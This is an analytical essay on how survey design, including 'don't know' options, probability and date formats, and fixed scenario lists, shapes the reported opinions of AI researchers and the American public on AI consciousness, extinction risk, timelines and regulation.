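In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. Both groups answered the same questions about whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning that they would perceive and feel things from their own point of view. Nobody knows how to test for this, so the topic is useful for studying when experts will say they don't know.

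The form included "I don't know" beside two five-point scales, one for agreement and one on whose expertise matters. For forecasts, respondents instead gave probabilities or dates and then rated their confidence in them.

People who took no side could choose the agreement scale's neutral midpoint or answer "I don't know." The table gives the shares Dreksler and colleagues report for agreement and disagreement, along with the remainder. If the percentages cover everyone who saw the statement, the remainder contains both the neutral and the "I don't know" answers.

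| Statement about AI systems with subjective experience | Group | Agree | Disagree | Took no side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build them | AI researchers | 17% | 59% | 24% |
| | US public | 41% | 31% | 28% |
| They are more dangerous to humanity than AI systems without it | AI researchers | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| | US public | 59% | 14% | 27% |
| Governments should regulate them now | AI researchers | 41% | 40% | 19% |
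| Governments should ban them | US public | 31% | 41% | 28% |

The last column gives the highest possible share who ticked "I don't know", which for AI researchers is between 19% and 29%. Researchers were hardly more likely than the public to take a side. On the two statements with figures for both groups, the gaps were four points and two points, in opposite directions. Each respondent saw a random seven of 14 statements, so about 290 researchers and 410 members of the public rated each one. With groups of that size, a gap of up to about six points could easily be due to chance.

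The share of researchers who took no side varied more between statements than the public's share, which was 27% or 28% on all three of its statements. Researchers took no side least often on whether governments should regulate now, and most often on whether such systems would be more dangerous. The 10-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The danger question requires a prediction, and a researcher can have firm political views about what governments should do without being able to predict how a machine that feels would behave.

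Even with an "I don't know" option, the researchers who gave an opinion split 41% to 40% on immediate regulation. Guessing pulls results towards an even split, but people without a view could say so here. Some of the division must therefore be real disagreement, unless many researchers still preferred to guess.

### Neutral answers and missing bases

In other surveys of AI researchers, it is unclear what a middle answer means. Tech Brew (2025) describes one in which 51% said that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. A neutral answer may reflect a considered view, such as that the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet.

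A neutral answer could also come from someone with no view. In the British interviews of 2008, between 69% and 84% of the people who chose the middle answer had no opinion. If AI researchers behaved the same way, 17 to 21 of the 25 percentage points in the neutral category would be people with no view. That estimate is probably too high, because the British team deliberately chose subjects that few people had thought about. But even a much lower figure would mean that a sizeable group had no opinion on a question central to their field.

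Policy questions raise the same difficulty. In the 2023 ESPAI, 675 researchers said what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. According to AI Impacts, 34.7% chose a slower rate, 38.4% a faster one and 26.9% the current speed. The current speed was the middle of five answers and the natural choice for someone with no view.

Three years later, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Opinion may well have shifted since the survey that found 34.7%, given how fast AI has moved since 2023. But the two surveys asked different questions, one about what would make researchers optimistic and the other about what they favour, and the figures are comparable only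 if the answer options and the groups used to calculate the percentages are similar too. For example, a 52% majority could grow or fall below half if the survey team changed whether it counted people who chose a middle answer.

### Knowing more or feeling obliged to know

AI researchers might choose a don't-know option less often than the public because they know more about the question, or because they feel that an expert ought to have an answer.

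If knowledge makes researchers less likely to decline, they should decline less often than the public on questions about what AI systems can do, and about as often on subjects outside their training, such as consciousness, politics or human survival. If pride is the reason, they should decline less often on any question presented as being about AI, even when it concerns those other subjects.

The results on subjective experience fit the knowledge explanation better. Researchers knew enough about capabilities to differ from the public. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, while no majority of researchers thought so for any of the tasks. But researchers took no side as often as the public did on whether systems with subjective experience would be dangerous, a question that knowing how to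 train a model does little to answer.

The researchers were also about as confident in their forecasts as the public, with medians of 51% and 52% on a scale from 0% to 100%. Both groups' median forecast gave AI with subjective experience an even chance of existing by 2050. Experts who felt pressure to look knowledgeable would have rated themselves more confident than the public did. These researchers seem to have recognised that they were not experts on subjective experience in AI, at least when the survey let them say so.

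ESPAI respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines still gave numbers. They may have done so out of pride, because the instructions asked for a best guess, or because of the payment. Grace and colleagues offered every participant $50 or an equivalent gift to charity after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate, and people who accept a fee may feel they owe an answer to every question. The payment also persuaded less interested researchers to take part, and they are the people most likely to lack a view on extinction. A don't-know option therefore matters more when a survey reaches beyond enthusiasts.

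A more direct test would separate the neutral answers from the "I don't know" answers in the last column of the table. If AI researchers use the middle answer to save face, as some people in the British interviews seem to have done, they would give more neutral answers and fewer "I don't know" answers than the public, even though the totals match. A survey team could also adapt the invented-laws test by asking researchers to rate the promise of a safety technique that does not exist. Anyone who rated it, rather than saying they had never heard of it, would be answering without knowledge of the technique.

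## Probability, date and scenario questions that leave no way to decline

An AI researcher with no view on extinction must still enter a number when a survey question requires a percentage. They may take it from a stock phrase such as "fifty-fifty" or from other numbers on the form. Most evidence that people do this comes from the general public, but some AI researchers' answers show similar signs.

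### Fifty-fifty and other round answers

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who answer 50% mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense that they can't tell, rather than a probability of 50%. Surveys with an open box for the answer collect too many of these 50s, and the excess shrinks when people mark a printed scale from 0% to 100%. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues later developed a way to redistribute the extra 50s and applied it to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution, so they did not think the problem was confined to the public.

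Respondents answer the ESPAI extinction question by writing a number in an open box. Suppose that 80 researchers with a view answer it, and that 16 of them write 0%, 20 write 1%, 24 write 5%, 12 write 10% and 8 write 30%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 6.25%. If 20 researchers with no view then join them and all write 50%, the median is still 5%, but the mean rises to 15%, and the share who put the risk at 10% or more rises from 25% to 40%. The median would not move until 40 people, a third of the enlarged group, had joined and written 50%.

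The real ESPAI answers have a similar shape, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Researchers who are sincerely very worried would produce the same gap, so we can't tell from the median and mean how many people were guessing. But guesses of 50% distort the mean and the share of answers above a threshold the most.

The older Americans' answers about dementia suggested that not every 50% means the respondent has no opinion. Survey teams also treat answers near 50% as a sign of doubt. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that people could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience, the median answer was 60% among both researchers and the public. They took this to mean that both groups were unsure. But a researcher who had studied the tests for subjective experience and expected them to work in six cases out of ten would have given the same answer.

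In ESPAI, AI Impacts summarised the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and asked how likely this was to be broadly correct. The five answers ran from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely", with "about even chance" (41–60%) in the middle. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have been evenly balanced on the argument over those seven years, but people choosing answers at random would also produce that median.

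Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari found in 2010 that Americans tend to round the probabilities they report to multiples of five, except close to 0% and 100%, where they use single percentage points. They proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how much that person rounds. An answer of "50" may mean anything from 25% to 75% if the person only ever writes 0, 50 or 100, but probably means something between 47.5% and 52.5% if the person uses every multiple of five.

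Rounding matters most at a threshold. A researcher who thinks the risk of extinction is about 8% and rounds to 10% joins the group that news reports describe as seeing at least a one-in-ten chance. The preprint of the 2023 ESPAI describes this group inconsistently. Its text says that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10% chance", while a chart of the same figures covers answers of 10% or higher. The chart must be right, because the median answer was exactly 10% on the question about losing control of AI and 5% on the other two versions, so no more than half of the answers to any version were above 10%. The 51.4% can only belong to the question about losing control, and it must include some people who answered exactly 10%. A majority therefore gave at least 10% on that question, but at most half gave a higher figure.

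### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The answer format can determine the probability people report, as a "1 in X" test by Karger and colleagues suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, published it in 2023. College graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5% when they answered as a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they saw the lightning example and similar ones and filled in the X.

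The first answer makes extinction 15,000 times as likely as death by lightning, and the second makes it one-fiftieth as likely. Few people who firmly held either view would give the other when asked differently. More likely, most had no estimate and took their idea of a suitable number from the question.

The test changed both the unit and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought that a percentage leads people to choose between 1 and 99, since everyday percentages describe things like the chance that a party wins an election. Another thought that the rare examples had most of the effect, and proposed showing percentages beside very rare events and odds beside common ones, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If odds with common examples still produced tiny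 answers, the unit would be responsible.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, most of whom already had views on the risks. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the effect on AI researchers were a thousand times smaller than on the public, it would still divide their estimates by 750, turning a median of 5% into about 1 in 15,000.

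Grace objects that the effect has turned up only once. She also doubts that 5% really stood for a tiny number, because many ESPAI respondents wrote 10% or 50%. It would be odd, she argues, if they also meant tiny chances, or if their answers were sincere and only the ones near 5% were confused. Even if the effect were real and widespread, she adds, the answers people give after reading about lightning would not necessarily be more reliable.

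Her last point is right, but it does not justify the percentage format. If the lightning examples push people without a view towards tiny numbers, a percentage box may push them towards larger ones, and neither answer is an estimate they already held. The argument about 10% and 50% is stronger, because it shows that AI researchers as a group did not mean one in a million, but not that those who wrote 5% meant 5%.

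Experts can give very small numbers when a survey makes them think in detail. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median for the period to 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The questions gave specific dates and conditions, and these experts had answered similar ones in earlier rounds. Most ESPAI respondents were asked the extinction question once, at the end of a 15-minute survey.

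### Ranges to tick instead of a box

Some survey teams list ranges instead of using an open box. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one such survey, taken at a public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed his case with Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 filled in the same short survey before and after.

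Respondents answered the ESPAI extinction question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The seven answer options were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Before the event, the median answer was 40–60%, which the form described as "roughly a coin flip", and the mean was 50.5%, which Kestin and Soares calculated using the midpoint of each range.

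The midpoints of the seven ranges average exactly 50%. If everyone in the hall had ticked a range at random, the expected mean would have been 50% and the median would most likely have been 40–60%, matching the real results. The extinction figures alone therefore could not show whether the answers came from worried people who knew the arguments or from people with no idea. The rest of the survey shows that most of the audience were not guessing. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 47% described their knowledge of the arguments as "a great deal" or "expert level".

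Ranges also limit how small an answer can be. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to tick "under 5%", and the analysis counts that answer as 2.5%. The ranges are narrow at the ends and wide in the middle, so moving up one range can mean an increase of anywhere from a few percentage points to 20.

The changes after the event suggest that some people held their first answers loosely. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved to a higher range within about an hour, none moved down, and the average rise was 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their answers and two moved down. Kestin and Soares think the newcomers were updating their beliefs, since people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. They concede that an audience that had just heard a talk on extinction may have felt some pressure to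 give high numbers. Either way, the newcomers' first answers were poor guides to what they would say an hour later, as Zaller and Feldman's account predicts.

Kestin and Soares compare their audience's 50% with the 5% median in ESPAI, and warn against attributing the gap to any one cause. The audience chose to attend a lecture on extinction, the added instruction may have raised estimates, more than two years had passed, and AI had advanced a great deal. The list of ranges is another difference. A split-ballot experiment comparing the box with the ranges would isolate the effect of the ranges.

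### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Dates offer a better test, because ESPAI randomly assigned respondents to two formats. One fixed the probabilities and asked for years, and the other fixed the years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, machines were forecast to have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task in 17 years with fixed probabilities and in 34 years with fixed years. Fixed years also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives a combined forecast of 24 years.

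The raw answers, listed in Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), show the same gap before any curve-fitting. Among researchers who had to name dates, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of such machines, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. Researchers who had to name probabilities gave 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. So the first group put the chance within 20 years at 50%, and the second put it at 30%.

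All six medians are round numbers, and each set of three rises in an orderly way, as it would if people were filling in a plausible-looking series. A researcher with no forecast may write a low, a middle and a higher percentage when given 10, 20 and 40 years, or a few years, a couple of decades and half a century when given 10%, 50% and 90%. Either row can be completed without forming a view about AI. This explanation of the gap is a conjecture, and people with real but vague expectations could produce the same pattern.

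Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues report even odds of machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but even odds of machines being able to take over all occupations only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. The occupations question came after others about particular jobs, and thinking through real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. It also didn't tell respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these reasons, if any, explains the 69-year gap.

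People who read about the survey mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the forecast for tasks, and none gave only the forecast for occupations. He prefers to merge the answers to both questions, which puts a 20% chance of full automation at 2048 and an 80% chance at 2103. He also allows that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. That description is accurate for respondents who had no date in mind before the survey.

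Analysts can also lose the doubt that respondents do express. ESPAI's analysts fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the curve tended to match two points and ignore the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which nearly eliminated the respondent's 10% chance of a longer wait. The effect on the combined forecast is tiny because most fits are acceptable, but the individual curves are a poor record of how unsure each person was.

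### The missing "never"

One possible explanation for the gap between 17 and 34 years is that some researchers think such machines may never exist. They can write 0% when asked for the chance within 40 years, but when asked for the date at which the chance reaches 50%, they see an empty box labelled "years". AI Impacts' 2022 form let people type "never" but didn't mention that they could.

The analysts coded "never" as 100,000,000 years, which is large enough that the mean shows roughly how many people typed it. About 857 researchers had to name dates for machines that can do every task, so a single "never" would raise the mean by about 117,000 years. Adamczewski gives the mean date for a 50% chance as 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one. The mean for a 90% chance is 457,000 years, which suggests about four. The same arithmetic for the occupations question gives roughly two,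 three and four people for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, out of about 387.

An earlier survey, run in 2012 and 2013 by Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asked groups of AI experts for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, with a "never" box printed beside each. Of 170 respondents, 2 ticked "never" for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. About one in six therefore said the chance would never reach 90%, compared with about one in 200 who typed "never" on the ESPAI tasks question. Experts may have been more sceptical a decade earlier, but the difference resembles what happens when a survey replaces a skip button with a printed "don't know", because people rarely volunteer an answer that is not on the form. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so those averages describe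 only respondents who gave a date.

Dreksler and colleagues used both date formats in their survey on subjective experience in AI. They note that respondents who had to name dates could not choose "never", which may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. They separately asked for the probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience. The median was 10% among AI researchers and 25% among the public, with means of 29% and 37%.

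Anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance can't truthfully name a year by which the probability reaches 90%. At least half of the public therefore had no correct answer to the 90% question, but they answered it anyway. Members of the public who had to name a date put the 90% point at 2075, while those who had to name a probability gave only 60% by 2100. AI researchers who had to name a date said 2100, while those who had to name a probability gave 70% by that year.

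The lack of a "never" answer matters much less at the middle of the forecast. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that machines able to do every task will never exist, but ignores that possibility when asked for dates. The year they give for a 50% chance would then be the year when their actual probability is 45%. The ESPAI medians rise from 30% at 20 years to 50% at 40 years, about one point a year, so this mistake would make the date about five years too early. The gap between the two formats is 20 years. To explain all of it, the typical researcher would have to give "never" a 40% chance and ignore it completely. That is four times the median that Dreksler and colleagues found, although their question was about subjective experience, and researchers may be more or less doubtful about machines that can do every task.

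Adamczewski also finds the gap between formats for retail salespeople, even though few researchers think machines will never be able to do that job. More than a quarter of respondents given fixed years put the chance at 100% within 50 years. Yet the median probability this group gave for 2043 was 50%, while about 85% of those who had to name a date expected an even chance by that year. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted curves to the answers from their own survey, the median forecasts from the two formats did not differ significantly, even though only one format allowed for "never". The lack of a "never" option therefore distorts the far end of a forecast, where people use distant dates to express doubt, but it is not the main reason why ESPAI gives two answers for the even-odds date.

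In its 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked experts how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and only then asked when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a 62% chance that the event would happen, and an even chance that it would come by 2035 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Someone who thinks the event unlikely can say so in the first answer and doesn't have to invent a distant year in the second.

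### Three scenarios and nothing else

Scenario questions can also leave people without an answer, because the list may not include their view. The best-documented case is a question from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). A November 2025 report described three scenarios for the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress). In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a record label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

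Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the survey's list of scenarios had no "none of these" option and that its slowest scenario already assumed a lot of progress. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view. Bouchard also worried that a demanding scenario at the bottom of the scale would anchor respondents, leading them to treat it as the minimum and raise their expectations.

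Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the question in the discussion below the post but stressed that this was not an official position. He said respondents had to judge which scenario matched best, so someone who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose it. He argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers more careless, and that other questions in the report covered a wider range of outcomes. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

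His last remark supports the critic's case more than his own. Respondents who believe AI has already reached the slow scenario and will stop there have to give the same answer as those who believe it will fall well short of that scenario by 2030. The two groups disagree about the present as well as the future, but readers can't distinguish them in the results.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed no great distortion. The average for the slow scenario was only 28%, so most respondents apparently did not find it a very high bar. Bouchard replied that people could explain away any such result, taking a low figure as a sign that few respondents missed the extra option and a high figure as a sign that they had seen past the wording. Bouchard said that only a second version of the question, given to a random part of the panel, could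 settle the matter. That is correct, but Tereick's figure does limit one kind of distortion. Answers from people who wanted "none of these" because they expected less progress could have made up no more than that 28%, unless the list also changed what they expected. Tereick accepted that an option for progress "falling behind all of the three scenarios" might have improved the question.

Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel, looking back from the end of 2030, would choose each scenario, rather than giving the probability of each one. The report nevertheless presented the average of 23% for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, showed why the predicted share and the probability differ.

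Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90 panellists in 100 to recognise it. If it doesn't, they expect 20 in 100 to choose "rapid" anyway. Their best prediction of the share is

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36

The report would then have said that this expert gave rapid progress a 36% chance instead of 23%. The two figures are guaranteed to match only if the expert expects every panellist to judge correctly. Different beliefs can also produce the same answer. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel, or from someone who expects the panel to answer at random whatever happens.

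Many respondents probably did not do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and one of the participating forecasters later admitted misreading it. As titotal points out, nobody now knows which question people thought they were answering. A respondent who had no view about AI in 2030 had even less to go on, since they had to predict what other people would think about it. They could easily have split the panel into roughly equal thirds. The published averages of 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate, are compatible with a mixture of such answers and real forecasts.

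The institute asked about the panel's votes because those will be on record, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether "rapid progress" happened, so nobody can score a direct prediction of it objectively. Ezra Karger of the institute gave the example of a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say is more useful than asking for his own opinion, and the institute can reward him for accuracy. In titotal's view, this was a good reason to include questions that can be scored but not to leave out the simple one, so he proposed also asking for the probability of each scenario.

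The Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report but left the question unchanged, since the answers were already in. The report had given the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but by early December 2025 it said instead that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose that scenario. The institute made the same correction in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel. Karger maintained that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and did not depend on this one question, and titotal agreed that the criticism did not undermine the rest of the report.

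In the May and June 2026 round, the institute asked experts for forecasts conditional on the scenarios. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Respondents did not have to choose a scenario, so someone who expected none of them could still answer. But respondents had to estimate the risk in a world they considered unlikely, and a person with no view of either world still had to supply two numbers.

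## What the option does to polls of the public on AI

Surveys of AI researchers seldom list a don't-know option, but some pollsters routinely offer one to the public. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI would make people better or worse at four things, and put "not sure" last on the list of answers. It was chosen by 16% for creative thinking, 17% for solving problems, and 20% each for making difficult decisions and forming meaningful relationships. Another 21% were not sure whether they wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives, and 33% were not sure whether they would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them.

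On each multiple-choice question that did not list "not sure", no more than 1% of people declined to answer. Just before the question on wanting more control, Pew asked people how much control they thought they had, and 1% gave no answer. People may find it easier to say how much control they have than how much they want, but the share was no higher on the other questions without the option, whatever the subject.

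People can report a worry without having a forecast, so the kind of question also affects how many choose "not sure" when it is offered. Only 7% were not sure how concerned they were that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, compared with 16–20% who were not sure about each of the four predictions about human abilities.

Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew often lists "not sure" because AI is not at the front of most people's minds. She compared the unsure to undecided voters, who may choose a side as events unfold. Some people have instead become unsure. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share who expected never to trust AI with important decisions fell from 63% to 54%, and the unsure rose from 23% to 33%. The share who expected to trust it stayed at 13%. If Pew had offered only yes and no, and the unsure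 had split evenly, trust in AI would have appeared to rise by five points.

### Too fast, about right or too slow

Three polls from 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI in similar words. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes that poll, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full split. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February and listed "not sure" as an answer. Fox News polled voters in January, and *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports the results. The last column of the table is the share left after adding up the three substantive answers.

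| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% (not sure) |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Fox News and AP-NORC appear not to have listed a don't-know option, since their reported answers add up to nearly 100%. The share answering "too fast" was about the same in the Pew and AP-NORC polls, so the two polls differed almost entirely in the other two answers.

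There are two explanations of how the 16% who were unsure would answer a poll without that option, and they predict different results. If their views divide the same way as everyone else's, as satisficing theory implies, the split should be 75% too fast, 23% about right and 2% too slow. If they guess evenly among the three answers, it should be 68%, 24% and 7%. The AP-NORC figures are closer to the guessing prediction, especially on "too slow", which was chosen by four times the share in the Pew poll. People without a view may also prefer "about right" because it is the middle answer, which would help to explain the 33% in the Fox News poll.

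But AP-NORC also interviewed people seven months after Pew did, and asked about the development of AI in the United States. Mentioning the country may have reminded some people of competition with China and made them more likely to answer "too slow". In May, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is…* The share answering "too fast" varied by 12 points across four polls in one year. Differences in wording, sample and date could easily hide an effect of the "don't know" option or make one appear where there is none.

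Changing the base between polls can also produce a false trend. In the February Pew poll, 63% of everyone asked said "too fast", but the share rises to 75% if the unsure are dropped. Comparing that 75% with the 64% of everyone asked in September would suggest an 11-point fall in worry, although the share of everyone asked was nearly the same in both months.

### Harm, danger and regulation

Polls on whether AI will do people more harm than good follow a similar pattern. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 Pew poll that asked adults whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them personally. 43% expected harm, 24% expected benefit and 33% were not sure. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a comparable question on people's daily lives. In April 2025, 44% expected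 more harm, 38% expected more good and 18% had no opinion. The share expecting harm was nearly the same in both polls, but the share expecting benefit was 14 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll, which had fewer undecided people. Among people who took a side, 64% expected harm in the Pew poll and 54% in the Quinnipiac poll.

By March 2026, the share with no opinion in the Quinnipiac poll had fallen to 11%. The share expecting harm had risen to 55%, while the share expecting good had slipped to 34%. This fits Yam's comparison with undecided voters if most of the people who made up their minds turned against AI.

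Opinions about AI's danger to humanity are harder to compare across polls because pollsters ask about different things. In June 2025, 57% of Pew respondents rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and 11% were not sure. In September 2026, most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026). Someone who has no idea how likely such harm is can still truthfully say it worries them, so the two results measure different opinions.

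The share of people who are unsure about AI regulation depends heavily on how specific the question is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in February and March 2026 that 1% of respondents were not sure whether the government regulates AI too much or too little, but 33% were not sure whether federal or state governments should take the lead. In the June and July round, 68% thought there was too little regulation, 22% thought the amount was about right, 8% thought there was too much, and 1% were again not sure. Forming a view on federal and state powers takes more knowledge than having a general complaint about government. The 1% may also be so low because the form didn't display "not sure" on that question, since polls without the option get similar figures.

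Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March 2026 which of two risks was bigger. Letting companies develop AI with limited regulation worried 43% more, while 33% were more worried about strict rules, because they might allow a country like China to take the lead. Another 23% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure would turn the 43% plurality into a 57% majority.

Readers can't tell from a polling company's name whether its questions include the option. YouGov conducts polls for CBS News, which in May 2026 published results for a question on how AI will affect the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026). 65% of respondents said AI will decrease the number, 18% said it will increase it and 17% said it will have no effect. These add up to 100%, so no respondents were reported as unsure. A month earlier, YouGov's own survey, *AI Usage* (2026), had a "not sure" column in its results.

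### What split-ballot tests have covered

No pollster appears to have published a split-ballot test of the "not sure" option on an AI question. Elkjær and Wlezien's test covered issues such as abortion and taxes, and Pew's covered foreign leaders and Chinese universities.

Pollsters have tested the wording of AI questions instead. In April 2023 YouGov divided respondents into three groups and asked each whether it supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question included no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour, and 60% with arguments on both sides. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, had earlier asked 2,000 Americans whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" need careful management. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the choice of term did not change the answers.

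These tests suggest that small changes in wording have little effect, but they can't show how many people answer without having a view, because all three of YouGov's groups could contain the same share of guessers and still give matching results.

GovAI offered a don't-know option on almost every question. According to its *Appendix A*, analysts replaced each "don't know" or missing answer with the average for the whole sample. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but it narrows the differences between groups. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Older people who answer average 70, but 30% of older people say "don't know". Younger people who answer average 40, and 10% of younger people say "don't know". The analysis would then put older people at 64 and younger people at 41, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 23. GovAI partly guarded against this by adding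 a separate indicator for such answers when they exceeded 10% of the total.

### Who is unsure

The February 2026 Pew survey shows most clearly who chooses "not sure" on AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports what different groups expect from AI over the next 20 years. The table gives the share of each group who were not sure.

| Group | Effect on society | Effect on them personally |
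|---|---|---|
| All adults | 13% | 19% |
| Men | 12% | 16% |
| Women | 15% | 22% |
| Aged 18–29 | 8% | 12% |
| Aged 65 and over | 21% | 29% |
| Lower income | 19% | 27% |
| Upper income | 8% | 11% |
| Heard a lot about AI | 8% | 12% |
| Heard a little | 16% | 24% |
| Heard nothing | 50% | 53% |

How much people have heard about AI matters far more than their gender. It may also explain part of the age difference, since 61% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% of those 65 and over. Gottfried and colleagues don't break these answers down by education, but income is a rough substitute because better-educated people tend to earn more.

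The non-attitude account predicts these differences, but listing the option did not remove every non-attitude. About half of the people who had heard nothing about AI still gave an opinion on its effect on society over two decades, and 25% expected it to be negative. The group had only 127 people, so these figures could be off by as much as ten points. Some of these people may have reasoned from the words "artificial intelligence", as people did from the name of the Monetary Control Act.

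Leaving out unsure respondents can widen or narrow the gaps between groups, because some groups are unsure more often than others. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI's effect on society to be negative, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Without the unsure, the figures are 52% and 44%, and the gap falls from 13 points to 8, so the original gap was partly because older people were more often unsure. The gap between men and women on AI's personal effect widens instead. Of all respondents, 33% of women and 27% of men expected a negative effect, a gap of 6 points. Among those with a view, the shares were 43% and 33%, a gap of 10 points.

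### The gap between the public and experts

The option can affect comparisons between the public and experts even more, because the two groups use it at very different rates. McClain and colleagues compared the 5,410 adults in Pew's August 2024 poll with 1,013 US-based experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Both groups were asked whether they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Among the public, 55% wanted more, 19% were comfortable with what they had and 26% were not sure. Among the experts, 57% wanted more, 38% were comfortable and 4% were not sure.

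McClain and colleagues concluded that similar shares of the public and the experts want more control. This is true when everyone asked is counted, with the experts two points ahead. Among people who took a side, though, 74% of the public and 60% of the experts wanted more control, a 14-point lead for the public.

Without a "not sure" answer, either the public or the experts could have appeared more likely to want more control. If every unsure member of the public had asked for more control, the public's figure would have been 81%. If none had, it would have stayed at 55%, below the experts' 57%.

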